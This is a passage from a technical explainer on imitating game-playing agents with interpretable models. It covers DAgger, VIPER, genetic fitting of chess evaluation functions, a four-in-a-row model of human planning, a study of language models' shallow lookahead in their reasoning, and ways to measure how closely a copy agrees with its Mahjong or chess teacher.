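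This worst case can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction to make the next. With an error rate of 1% and 100 items, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if someone corrected the program after each item. The formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which a mistake reverses all later predictions until another mistake reverses them again.

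Mistakes in copying the teacher often matter less in Mahjong. Li and colleagues point out that players can often discard several useless tiles in any order. If the copy discards them in a different order from the teacher, it will usually hold the same tiles as the teacher again a turn or two later. Other mistakes last, since a player cannot take back a discard, and one that completes an opponent's hand ends the game.

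A better bound accounts for this difference. Let u be the most that a single wrong move can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the positions that the copy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues show that:

extra cost ≤ uTε

To see why, we can replace the copy with the teacher one move at a time, starting with the last move. Each replacement matters only if the two would choose different moves, and then it saves at most u points. After T replacements, the teacher is playing the whole game. If u is 3, a copy with a 1% error rate loses at most 0.6 points over 20 moves, instead of 4. But ε is the copy's error rate in the positions it reaches itself, and a record of the teacher's games doesn't show what the teacher would do in many of them.

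### DAgger: querying the teacher in the copy's positions

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing answers. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Fit a copy to games that the teacher played.
2. Let the copy play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Get the teacher's move for each of those positions.
4. Add the new positions and moves to the old ones, fit a new copy to all of them, and return to step 2.

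The final program is the copy that does best in a validation test. The teacher can also make some of the moves in the early rounds, because a poor copy would otherwise spend most of its time in positions that a better one never reaches.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, the copy was a simple formula that learned from a human's steering and computed its own from a small version of the screen image. They measured how often the kart fell off a track floating in space. A copy fitted only to the human's own laps didn't improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps are all alike and contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and it never fell off after fifteen rounds.

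In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the game's future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its record had no examples of Mario standing right against one. The copy fitted to that record often got stuck there, and again more data of the same kind didn't help. DAgger's copies also got stuck at first, but then the teacher supplied the moves for getting free. The best of these copies covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 distance units per stage.

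DAgger has a guarantee similar to the uTε bound. After enough rounds, at least one of the copies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best policy the copy could have expressed, averaged over all collected positions. DAgger therefore doesn't help with a teacher that no setting of the parameters can match. The proof also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single low point. The Mahjong template doesn't satisfy that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, though DAgger might still work well.

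### VIPER: giving more weight to costly mistakes

DAgger counts all disagreements with the teacher equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a case in which this favours the worse copy. In one version, a player starts in the middle of a corridor, with a reward of 30 points just below a square near the left end and a reward of 29.5 points at the right end. The teacher walks left, turns down at that square and collects 30. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but earns 29.5.

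Their method, VIPER, uses more information from the teacher than its moves. Many game-playing networks estimate the value of every available move, meaning the total reward to expect if the teacher plays on from there. VIPER gives each position a weight:

weight = value of the teacher's move − value of the worst move

In Pong, a video game where players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, the paddle's moves hardly matter while the ball is far away. The three possible moves might have values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, which gives the position a weight of 0.02, the difference between the best and worst values. Just before the ball arrives, the values might be 0.90, −0.60 and −0.70, which gives a weight of 1.6. VIPER runs the same loop as DAgger but samples training positions in proportion to their weights, so the second position would appear 80 times as often as the first. It then fits a decision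 tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the position that ends in a move. If the teacher gives only probabilities for its moves, VIPER uses their logarithms as values.

Bastani and colleagues compared the two methods on Pong, where the highest possible score is 21. The teacher worked from screen images, while the trees used a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The inputs could differ because the method needs only the teacher's moves and values. The table gives the number of nodes (questions and final moves) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

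| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes is still too large for a person to understand. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that software could prove things about them. For a simplified Pong without an opponent, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A proof tool then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The neural network teacher did not have this fault, which Bastani and colleagues traced to one bad move in the tree. They added a question at the top of the tree to prevent that move, and the tool then proved that the tree never loses. The example shows that people can read and repair such a copy, but also that they risk mistaking its faults for the teacher's.

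VIPER also got a perfect score on a simple balancing task with a tree of only three nodes. For a simulated running robot, it needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, slightly below the network's 4,189. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that the trees are smaller than DAgger's but not the best possible for their size.

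The weights may also be less useful in Mahjong than in Pong. They depend on the worst move available, and a player with 14 tiles nearly always has at least one terrible discard. A position could therefore get a high weight even when all the sensible discards are about equally good.

### When there is only an archive

Li and colleagues use neither DAgger nor VIPER. They fit each copy to recorded games because, they say, this provides a direct and stable objective. They had the two programs play thousands of new games, so they could probably also have put them in positions that the copy had reached. That would have been the natural next step for a copy meant to play well by itself.

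Li and colleagues had no such choice with the human player. People can take part in DAgger, as the driver in the kart experiment did, but Li and colleagues had only a public archive of the MahjongSoft player's moves. The archive contains no values for the moves the player rejected, so they could not compute VIPER's weights either.

Such an archive can still be enough if its positions are varied. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees using only recordings of simulated traffic. The teachers were two hand-written programs that controlled vehicles' speed on five road layouts. Trees fitted to recordings from all five layouts predicted the teachers' choices with over 90% accuracy, even after heavy simplification, and most of them could drive for long periods with few collisions or jams. A tree fitted only to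 the largest layout also did well on the others, but one fitted only to the smallest did badly, probably because too few arrangements of vehicles occurred there.

Mahjong archives have the advantage of variety, since the tiles are shuffled for every game and 34,000 deals produce many different hands. The template should also help in unfamiliar positions, because it still lists the winning hands within reach and calculates their values, whereas a large network may have no similar examples in its training data. But shuffling doesn't supply examples of what the player avoids. Someone who never breaks up a promising hand leaves no record of how they would continue afterwards, so if the copy makes that mistake, its next moves depend on parameters fitted to other situations.

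## Templates for chess and four-in-a-row

Researchers fitted templates for chess and four-in-a-row without the gradient descent that Li and colleagues used for Mahjong. The chess template learned from a stronger program's scores. The four-in-a-row template imitates human players and has parameters for their oversights as well as their preferences. Unlike Mxplainer's template, both search through future moves by each side.

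### A small evaluation function for chess

A traditional chess program has a search and an evaluation function. The search plays through possible continuations, and the evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. The score combines bonuses and penalties, such as a bonus for an extra knight or a penalty for an exposed king. Programmers measure it in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so a score of 300 means an advantage of about three pawns. The program chooses the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well.

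Chess programmers closely guard their evaluation functions, but their programs usually display a score for the current position. In *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008) used such scores to imitate an evaluation function whose parameters they treated as unknown. Their teacher was Falcon, a grandmaster-level program with more than 100 evaluation parameters and several thousand lines of evaluation code. Their template was Maestro, a weaker program with fewer than 40 parameters. The two programs use the same search and differ only in how they evaluate positions.

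The best copy has 35 fitted values, including these:

| Parameter | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen | 83, 322, 323, 478, 954 | The pieces themselves |
| Rook behind a passed pawn | 48 | A rook supporting a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop |
| Bishop pair | 44 | Having both bishops |
| Rook on the seventh rank | 32 | A rook on the row where the opponent's pawns start |
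| Doubled pawn (penalty) | 21 | Two pawns of one colour in the same column |
| Isolated pawn (penalty) | 10 | A pawn with no friendly pawns in the neighbouring columns |
| Queen mobility | 0 | The moves available to the queen |

A chess player can read these numbers directly. A queen is worth almost exactly two rooks, and having both bishops adds about half a pawn. A pawn is worth 83 instead of the traditional 100, perhaps because pawns also earn bonuses for advancing. The zero for queen mobility means the copy ignores that feature.

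### Fitting with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the better ones. Earlier researchers had tried this in chess by making the candidates play each other, but it took too long. David and colleagues calculate that if 100 candidates play ten games each, with one minute per side, one generation takes 2,000 minutes and fifty take about 70 days. Comparing a candidate's scores with Falcon's requires no games.

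The researchers took one random position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games. Falcon searched each position two moves deep, one move for each side, and the researchers stored its score. They used half the positions for fitting and the other half for testing. They treated White as the side to move in every position because this was more likely to produce positions where one side was ahead in material. Without enough of those, the fitting would have had little evidence about what the pieces are worth.

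The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 candidates at random. Each is a row of 230 ones and zeros that encodes all the parameters. Each of the 30 smaller parameters has six digits, enough for any whole number from 0 to 63, and the five piece values share the other 50.
2. Pick 1,000 of the 5,000 fitting positions at random and score them with every candidate.
3. Calculate each candidate's error, which is the average difference between its score and Falcon's, ignoring the sign.
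4. Choose parents for the next generation, giving candidates with smaller errors a better chance.
5. Combine pairs of parents. With a probability of 75%, cut both rows at the same random place and swap the ends.
6. Flip a few digits at random, at a rate of 0.2%.
7. Add a second copy of the best candidate, delete the worst, and return to step 2.

The swap in step 5 lets a new candidate combine good values from both parents. If one parent has sensible piece values and the other has sensible pawn penalties, the new candidate may inherit both. The random flips introduce values that neither parent had.

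The best candidate's error was above 130 centipawns in the first few generations, fell below 50 by about generation 35, once the piece values were roughly right, and reached 28 after 300 generations. The final copy's error on the test positions was 30, so it had not merely adapted to the fitting positions. The run took 442 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

David and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because the parameters of a chess program depend on each other. Raising three of them may weaken the program unless a fourth rises too, which can mislead a method that improves the parameters in small steps. This is a good argument when the goal is playing strength, but the algorithm here minimises the difference from a fixed set of scores. If the evaluation function is a plain weighted sum, that difference has no suboptimal local minima, and ordinary regression would also find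 the best weights. The researchers don't print the full formula, so it is hard to tell whether this applies to Maestro. The genetic algorithm clearly worked, but the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary.

### Copying scores instead of moves

The Mahjong copies learn from their teachers' moves, whereas the chess copy learns from numerical scores of how good each position is. A score contains more information than a move, which shows only which option the teacher preferred. This helps explain why 5,000 positions were enough for the chess copy.

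What counts as a mistake also differs between the two kinds of copying. A copy that gave every position exactly twice Falcon's score would choose the same moves as Falcon, but its average error would be large. If Falcon scores two moves at 20 and 15 centipawns and a copy scores them at 10 and 25, each error is only 10 centipawns, but the copy chooses the other move. David and colleagues don't report how often their copy and Falcon choose the same move, and it can't be worked out from the average error of 30 centipawns.

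Most of the smaller parameters also have values below 30. Some of them multiply a count, such as the number of squares a bishop can reach, so their total effect can be larger. Even so, with an error of this size, several small parameters could be wrong.

Human teachers don't give a score for each position, so David and colleagues suggested taking several thousand positions from a player's games and favouring the candidates that choose the player's moves. They thought a few hundred games would be enough and that the resulting program might play like Kasparov, the former world champion. They also suggested fitting a copy to each of several players, then identifying who played an unknown game by finding the copy that agrees best with its moves. They had not yet tested either idea.

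### How well the chess copy plays

The original Maestro and the copy can be compared cleanly because they are the same program with different parameter values. Maestro's programmers set the original values by hand. Rating differences in the matches below are on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| Match of 300 games | Result | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
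| Falcon against the original Maestro | 199–101 | +118 |
| Falcon against the copy | 151.5–148.5 | +3 |
| The copy against the original Maestro | 202.5–97.5 | +127 |

Fitting closed almost the whole gap to the teacher without adding parameters. It also improved results against Crafty, a well-known outside program. The original Maestro scored 46.8%, the copy 59.0% and Falcon 57.8%.

The same researchers ran a longer match for an extended paper, *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (David, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2011). The copy beat Falcon by 544.5 to 455.5 over 1,000 games, a lead of 31 rating points with a margin of error of 17. The first match was too short to detect such a small difference. David and colleagues give two possible reasons why the copy could beat Falcon. The copy's shorter evaluation function runs faster, so it can search more positions in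 the same time. The copy also learned from scores that Falcon reached by searching two moves ahead, so its evaluation may already include some of what a short search would find.

A fitted version also competed in the 2008 computer chess championships in Beijing. Running on an ordinary laptop, it came second in the speed championship and sixth in the main one. Eight of its nine opponents ran on machines with 4 to 40 processor cores. It played each opponent only once per event, so the 300-game matches against commercial programs are better evidence. The copy scored 45.0% against Junior, 51.3% against Fritz and 57.5% against Hiarcs.

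All these results depend on the search that the copy shares with Falcon, so they don't show whether the method would work for a teacher whose search is different or unknown. The search alone is not enough, since a version with random parameters scored only 3 points in 300 games against Falcon.

### A template that can overlook things

A human player's search is also unknown. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) built a template in which the search itself has adjustable parameters, to find out whether skilled players plan further ahead than beginners, a question psychologists had debated for decades.

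The four-in-a-row game is a larger form of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. There are about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is still going, so planning helps, but the game is simple enough for a small program to model.

The template's evaluation function counts patterns. For a position with Black to move, it is:

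V = centre + C × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄) − (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄) + noise

Here n is the number of times each pattern occurs for Black, and m is the number for White. The four patterns are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The first three count only if the player can still complete the line. The centre term has its own weight and favours the player whose pieces are closer to the middle of the board.

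The factor C adjusts for whose turn it is. If both players have three in a row and it is Black's turn, Black is about to win before White can move again. With a weight of 4 for three in a row and a C of 1.5, those two patterns contribute 1.5 × 4 − 4 = 2 points in Black's favour. If C were 1, they would cancel out.

The noise is a random number, different for each position the program evaluates. Its typical size is fixed at 1. A parameter for it would be redundant, since doubling the noise, all the weights and the pruning threshold described below would leave every choice unchanged.

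### One move in four-in-a-row, step by step

The template has ten parameters: five weights, the factor C, and four numbers that govern the search. The program chooses a move like this:

1. With a small probability, the lapse rate, play a random move and skip the other steps.
2. Go through all the places where a pattern could occur and ignore each one with a certain probability, the drop rate. The program ignores these patterns until it has chosen its move.
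3. Evaluate the position after each legal move. Discard every move whose value is further below the best one than the pruning threshold allows.
4. Find the line of play that is currently best for both sides, and go to the position at its end. Evaluate and prune the moves there in the same way.
5. Update the values along that line. A position is worth as much as the best move available to the player whose turn it is.
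6. Stop with a certain probability, the stopping probability. Otherwise return to step 4, unless the result of the game is already certain.
7. Play the move with the highest value.

Suppose Black has two moves left after pruning, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The program first explores the better one and finds three replies for White, which leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that gives Black 0.3, so Black's first move is now worth only 0.3. The move worth 1.8 is now the best, so the program explores it next. The program therefore explores mostly promising moves and searches some lines much more deeply than others.

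The template can also reproduce human mistakes, such as overlooking an immediate win or failing to block one. The program prunes moves before it checks whether any of them wins the game. If it has ignored a four-in-a-row in step 2, the winning move may look ordinary, and the program may discard it.

### Fitting a program that gives different answers

Fitting should find the parameters that make the player's recorded moves most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss used for Mahjong. But in this program, the probability of a move depends on every combination of ignored patterns, random noise and stopping times, and no practical formula adds these up.

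The obvious alternative, running the program many times and counting how often it chooses the player's move, can give an infinite loss. If ten runs produce no match, the estimated probability is zero, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Van Opheusden and colleagues use a method called inverse binomial sampling, which has no fixed number of runs. For each recorded position, it runs the program until the program chooses the player's move. If this happens on run K, the estimated loss is:

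1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

A match on the first run gives a loss of 0, a match on the second gives 1, and a match on the fourth gives about 1.83. A single estimate is very rough, but the average is exactly right. To see why, let p be the true probability of the player's move. The term 1/k appears in the sum only if the first k runs all miss, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^k. The average estimate is therefore:

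(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … = −ln p

This is the cross-entropy loss. For a move with a probability of 20%, it is 1.61, and finding a match takes five runs on average. A lapse rate above zero also ensures that the runs eventually end, because it gives every legal move some chance of coming up.

The estimates provide no gradients, so van Opheusden and colleagues use a search method that only compares the loss at different settings. Fitting one player takes about an hour on 20 processor cores, even though each player in their first experiment made only about 137 moves. The chess copy took less than eight minutes on one computer, because its evaluation function always gives the same score for the same position.

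### What the model shows about human players

In that first experiment, 40 people played against each other. The fitted copies predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting. With 20 squares empty, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The copies also predicted people's moves better than a model that always plays a correct move and chooses at random when several are equally good, so they must have captured something about the players besides the quality of their moves.

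To find out which parts of the template matter, the researchers compared it with 22 alternatives, some of which left out a single part. Removing the search, the pattern weights or the ignored patterns made its predictions worse. Eye movements support including the ignored patterns. When a player had missed something that a fully attentive model would have seen, the player had usually not looked at the relevant square.

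Another 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. The researchers converted each person's ten parameters into three measures: how far ahead the program searches, how often it ignores patterns, and how well its evaluations match the outcome under perfect play. They attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper search and 46 to ignoring patterns less often. Evaluation got slightly worse, which lowered ratings by about 7 points.

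Data from a mobile game partly confirmed this. Over their first 100 games, 1,000 users also searched deeper and overlooked less, but their evaluations improved too. They had started with worse evaluations than the people in the laboratory, so they had more to learn.

Editing a copy's fitted parameters can also produce useful new players, even when nobody can edit the teacher. The researchers took copies of people and doubled the amount of search, halved the noise, halved the drop rate, or combined these changes. They then used tournament results to select 30 programs, ranging in strength from slightly below the worst human to slightly above the best, as the computer opponents for most of the later experiments.

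### AlphaZero and the template's patterns

In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) used the template's patterns to study AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network through games against itself and combines it with a search. Their eight best AlphaZero players were on average about 90 rating points stronger than the best human.

They trained a simple classifier to detect the human patterns in the network's internal activity, but did not report fitting the template to these players. The classifier found three in a row but not two in a row. They also gave AlphaZero 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. It missed the win in 45% of them, sometimes because it blocked its opponent instead of building threats. Adding the human evaluation function, which includes patterns of two, to the network's output improved accuracy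 on the puzzles by 13%.

The exact numbers are uncertain, because a workshop version of the study with the same title (Lin, 2024) gives a failure rate of 93% and an improvement of 15%, and its abstract doesn't explain the difference. Both versions report that a very strong player can miss forced wins and may not use the patterns people use. Fitting a weight for two in a row to such a player's moves might still improve the predictions, but it wouldn't show that the network represents that pattern.

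### Language models that search without using the search

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of their search can be observed. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. The full reasoning was available for 14. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it. In a check of 140 trees, three quarters matched a human reader's version exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly.

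The trees were shallow, with the models looking an average of 1.8 moves ahead, counting moves by both sides, compared with 4 to 6 for people in the earlier study. These figures should be compared with caution because the human figure comes from a fitted model and the 1.8 figure comes from written text. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their template often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and that a version with a more sensible stopping rule gives lower depth estimates for people.

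Chen and colleagues then asked how the models use their trees. They kept the human template's patterns and weights but removed the pruning, the noise and the ignored patterns, and took each search tree from the text. Fitting was much easier because a formula gives the probability of each move when the tree is known, which let them use a gradient method instead of simulation. One of the 14 models had too few usable trees, which left 13.

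The study compared several ways of calculating a move's value. The full-tree version evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree and passes their values back up, as in the human template. The myopic version evaluates only the position right after each candidate move. A mixed version combines the two, and a parameter γ sets the weight of the deeper positions.

Suppose the position after move A has a value of 3, but the model's text includes a reply that would lower it to −2. Move B has a value of 1, and the text includes no reply to it. The myopic version scores A higher, and the full-tree version scores B higher. The mixed version gives A a score of 3 − 5γ, which is higher than B's score as long as γ is below 0.4.

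The myopic version predicted the moves of all 13 language models better than the full-tree version did. When the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. In the mixed version, γ was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite with people, whose moves were easier to predict with a search.

The choice of patterns could have caused this result. They came from a study of people, and if they evaluate deep positions badly, including those positions will make the predictions worse even if the language model does use them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with generic features, counting only how many pieces each player had in each line of four squares on the board. Each of the 14 possible combinations with at least one piece got its own weight, and so did the centre. The myopic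 version again fitted better for all 13 models, although its accuracy was higher for only 12. The parameter γ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others. The main result therefore holds, but at least one model may give deep positions some weight.

The researchers also tested whether the fitting could tell the two versions apart. They generated artificial moves from each version and fitted both versions to those moves. The correct version fit better for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception was the model with the least data.

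In a separate experiment that didn't rely on the template, the researchers removed parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Without the text about the chosen move, the models changed their choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs that mention no later moves, these rates fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring more of the text made little difference. This supports the myopic explanation, but a restored paragraph could contain a verdict such as "this move is strong", which the model may have reached by looking further ahead.

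The full-tree version also makes the strong assumption that the replies mentioned in the text are the only ones that matter. A language model that uses its lookahead in some other way would look myopic in this comparison. The evidence is strong that these models don't pass values back through their trees as the human template does, but weaker that deep lookahead has no influence at all. The models studied date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may plan differently.

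In the myopic version, the fitted parameter C determines how heavily the opponent's threats count compared with the player's own. Models with a higher C won more often, but the pattern weights showed no such relationship.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reuses a version of the search part of the human template as a model of an expert, and compares it with a simpler model of people who are new to a game. The expert model evaluates the whole board and searches ahead, but it takes its weights from the fitted beginner model. The two models can therefore share preferences but apply them differently.

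### What the parameters stand for in the three games

| | Chess | Four-in-a-row | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 35 | 10 | 126 |
| What the copy learns from | The teacher's scores | The player's moves | The teacher's moves |
| What the parameters describe | The worth of pieces and their placement | The worth of patterns, and how the player searches and overlooks things | The worth of winning hands and tiles, and the chance of drawing a tile |

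The chess parameters are the easiest to compare, because Falcon's scores put them all on one scale. For example, a bishop pair is worth about half a pawn in the copy. The Mahjong fan weights can't be compared this way, because they also reflect how hard each fan is to complete.

The weights in four-in-a-row are relative to the player's noise. If two people have the same preferences, the more consistent one will have larger weights for everything. The ratio between two weights is therefore a better guide to a person's preferences than either weight alone.

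Only the four-in-a-row template has parameters for what a player fails to notice. If someone rarely completes a certain pattern, they may not value it or may often overlook it, and the template can distinguish these to some extent. The Mahjong template always considers every hand on its list. If the human player on MahjongSoft often missed chances for Seven Pairs, the fitting could only lower the weight for that hand, and a reader would think the player disliked it. Someone could add random oversights to the Mahjong template, but its move probabilities would then probably require simulation, as they do for four-in-a-row, with 126 parameters to fit instead of ten.

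## Measuring how closely the copy matches the teacher

The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of test positions in which the copy chooses the teacher's move. Top-3 agreement is more lenient and counts a match if the teacher's move is among the copy's three highest-scoring moves. In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues give these top-3 figures for Mahjong:

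| Teacher | Top-3 agreement |
|---|---|
| The Seven Pairs program | 97.15% |
| The strongest program on Botzone | 93.47% |
| The human on MahjongSoft | 90.12% |

The first version of the paper also reports 71.95% top-1 agreement for the Botzone program, so the copy chose a different move in more than a quarter of the positions. That copy's top-3 agreement was 92.75%. The journal version's copy, which uses a revised formula for drawing tiles, does slightly better on top-3 and probably on top-1 as well.

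### Why top-1 is low and top-3 is high

The teacher's move was the first copy's second or third choice in 20.8% of the positions, which is the difference between that copy's two figures. Li and colleagues attribute the low top-1 agreement to useless tiles that a player can discard in any order. Suppose a player holds three such tiles and discards them in random order over the next three turns, drawing only useful tiles in the meantime. A copy that identifies all three correctly has a one-in-three chance of naming the first discard and a one-in-two chance of naming the second, and it is certain to name the third. Its top-1 agreement averages 61%, while its top-3 agreement is 100%.

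The explanation is plausible, since even a neural network with 34 million parameters, trained on the same teacher's moves, reached only 75.31%. But nobody has shown that all of the 20.8% is harmless. The Seven Pairs program would be a good check because it discards useless tiles in a fixed order, so a low top-1 figure for its copy would need a different explanation. Li and colleagues give only the top-3 figure for that copy. Another check would be to find the turns in the game logs where the copy picks a different tile from the teacher, and see whether the teacher discards the copy's choice in the next two or three turns. If so, they probably disagreed only about the order.

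Top-3 agreement has the opposite weakness, since it can count a real disagreement as a match. If a player can claim a discard for either a chow or a pung, the only three options may be pass, chow and pung. The copy then gets credit whichever it prefers, although claiming a tile is one of the bigger decisions in the game. It also gets full credit if it ranks the teacher's discard third, behind two tiles the teacher needs for its plan.

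### Which positions count

Most positions in a Mahjong record involve no real choice. After another player's discard, for example, a player usually has to pass. The first version of the paper counts only positions with more than two valid actions, which make up less than 30% of the total. Li and colleagues give a rough formula for converting their figures to all positions:

overall agreement = 70 + 0.3 × agreement in the counted positions

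For the Botzone program, this turns 71.95% into about 91.6%, although the copy is the same. On this scale, a copy that got every counted position wrong would still score 70%, and one that discarded at random from twelve different tiles would score about 72.5%. The lower figure is therefore more informative, and anyone comparing two published agreement rates should first check which positions they include.

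The formula also assumes that the copy matches the teacher in every position left out. This is certain when only one move is legal. But a player whose only possible claim is a pung can either take it or pass, and the copy may choose the wrong one.

Even a 71.95% match rate can make the copy seem closer to the teacher over a whole game than it is. If disagreements were independent, the chance of matching ten counted decisions in a row would be 0.7195^10, or about 4%. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult hands, which makes long runs of agreement more likely. For example, if the copy matched 90% of decisions in half the games and 54% in the other half, the average would still be 72%, but the chance of ten matches in a row would be about 18%. In either case, the copy will usually differ from the teacher at least once in the first ten decisions, though often only by discarding tiles in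 a different order.

### Agreement without any fitting

Two good players often choose the same move without having learned from each other, so an agreement rate needs a baseline. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives one for Maia, a neural network that predicts human chess moves. Its developers sorted online games by the players' ratings and trained a separate version on about 12 million games for each level. For players rated 1100, roughly beginners, Maia matches more than 50% of moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matches about 35% without being fitted to these players. Learning from beginners therefore raised Maia's match rate at least 15 percentage points above Stockfish's. At higher ratings, the gap shrinks to about 5 points.

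Li and colleagues don't report a comparable baseline for their Mahjong copies. All three copies use the same search, so they would probably agree on many discards even with very different parameters. An easy test would be to measure how often the copy of the Botzone program matches the human's moves. If it matched them almost as often as the copy of the human does, most of the agreement would come from the shared template, and we could learn little about the individual player from the fitted parameters.

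### How likely the copy makes the teacher's moves

Agreement rates ignore how confident the copy was. The cross-entropy loss used in fitting takes this into account, because it depends on the probability that the copy gives to the teacher's move. Suppose that two copies both match the teacher in seven positions out of ten:

| | Probability of the teacher's move when the copy matches | When it doesn't match | Average loss |
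|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident copy | 90% | 1% | 1.46 |
| Cautious copy | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |

The cautious copy scores better on this measure because it gives the teacher's move a substantial probability even when it ranks another move higher. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability that a copy assigns to the teacher's moves, which is 23% for the overconfident copy and 49% for the cautious one.

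A copy also scores better on likelihood if it treats interchangeable tiles as equivalent. But even a perfect copy has a loss above zero when the teacher picks among them at random, so a high loss does not always indicate a bad copy.

The drawback is that the readable program plays the move with the highest score and doesn't use the probabilities. Doubling every score would leave all its moves unchanged but make the probabilities more extreme and change the loss. Li and colleagues fit their copies with this loss but report agreement rates.

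### Weighting disagreements by their cost

A copy that disagrees with its teacher only about useless tiles is better than one that disagrees less often but breaks up nearly finished hands. Telling them apart requires a referee, a program that estimates the value of each move. The loss from a disagreement is the value of the teacher's move minus the value of the copy's move. A copy that disagrees in 28% of positions but loses nothing each time has an average loss of zero, while one that disagrees in only 5% but loses 4 points each time has an average loss of 0.2 points per decision.

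If the teacher gives values for its moves, as VIPER requires, those values can be used to score the copy's moves. The loss is then how much worse the copy's moves are than the teacher's, according to those values. An independent evaluator may rate some of the copy's moves above the teacher's, which makes the loss for those moves negative. Anyone reporting the average loss should say whether such improvements offset the mistakes, count as zero, or count as errors of the same size.

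In chess, a strong program can judge which of two moves is better. In Mahjong, the judging program also has to allow for the hidden tiles. One could play out the rest of the game many times after each of the two moves, rearranging the hidden tiles at random each time, and compare the average results. This would be slow, and the results would depend on the program that plays the remaining moves.

### Coverage and divergence

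Some copies suggest a move only in certain positions. A chess rule might say, for example, that if a piece can move to a square from which it attacks two enemy pieces, it should do so. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, evaluate such rules with two measures:

coverage = number of positions where the rule applies / number of all positions

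divergence = average distance between the rule's moves and the recorded move, over the positions where the rule applies

The distance comes from a chess program used as a referee. When a rule suggests several moves, divergence weights each move's distance by the probability the rule gives that move. Suppose the player made a move worth 40 centipawns, and the rule gives equal probability to two moves worth 40 and −160. If distance is the difference in value, the distances are 0 and 200, so this position contributes 100 to the average.

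Neither divergence nor the share of positions where a rule applies is enough alone. A rule that applies in 2% of positions can have a divergence near zero and still leave almost all of the teacher's play unexplained. A rule can also apply nearly everywhere because it is too vague to be useful.

Divergence handles interchangeable moves well, because moves of equal value have a distance of zero, but it also hides differences in style. An attacking player and a defensive one may choose equally good moves, and in Mahjong, the fan weights are meant to record a preference between equally promising hands. Someone studying preferences therefore also needs an agreement rate, and Krishnan and colleagues report accuracy as well. They learned their rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested them on 100 others. A rule that covers 10% of positions would apply to only about ten of those, too few for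 a precise estimate. They used Stockfish to evaluate the moves and found that the rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did.

The earlier study *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) used a different form of divergence, which compares a rule's moves with the referee's best move. It therefore measures the quality of the moves, not their fidelity to a human teacher. Krishnan and Martens tested seven rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. Their referees were Stockfish and the version of Maia for players rated 1100, each limited to looking one move ahead.

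| Rule | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Attack the king and another piece at once | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
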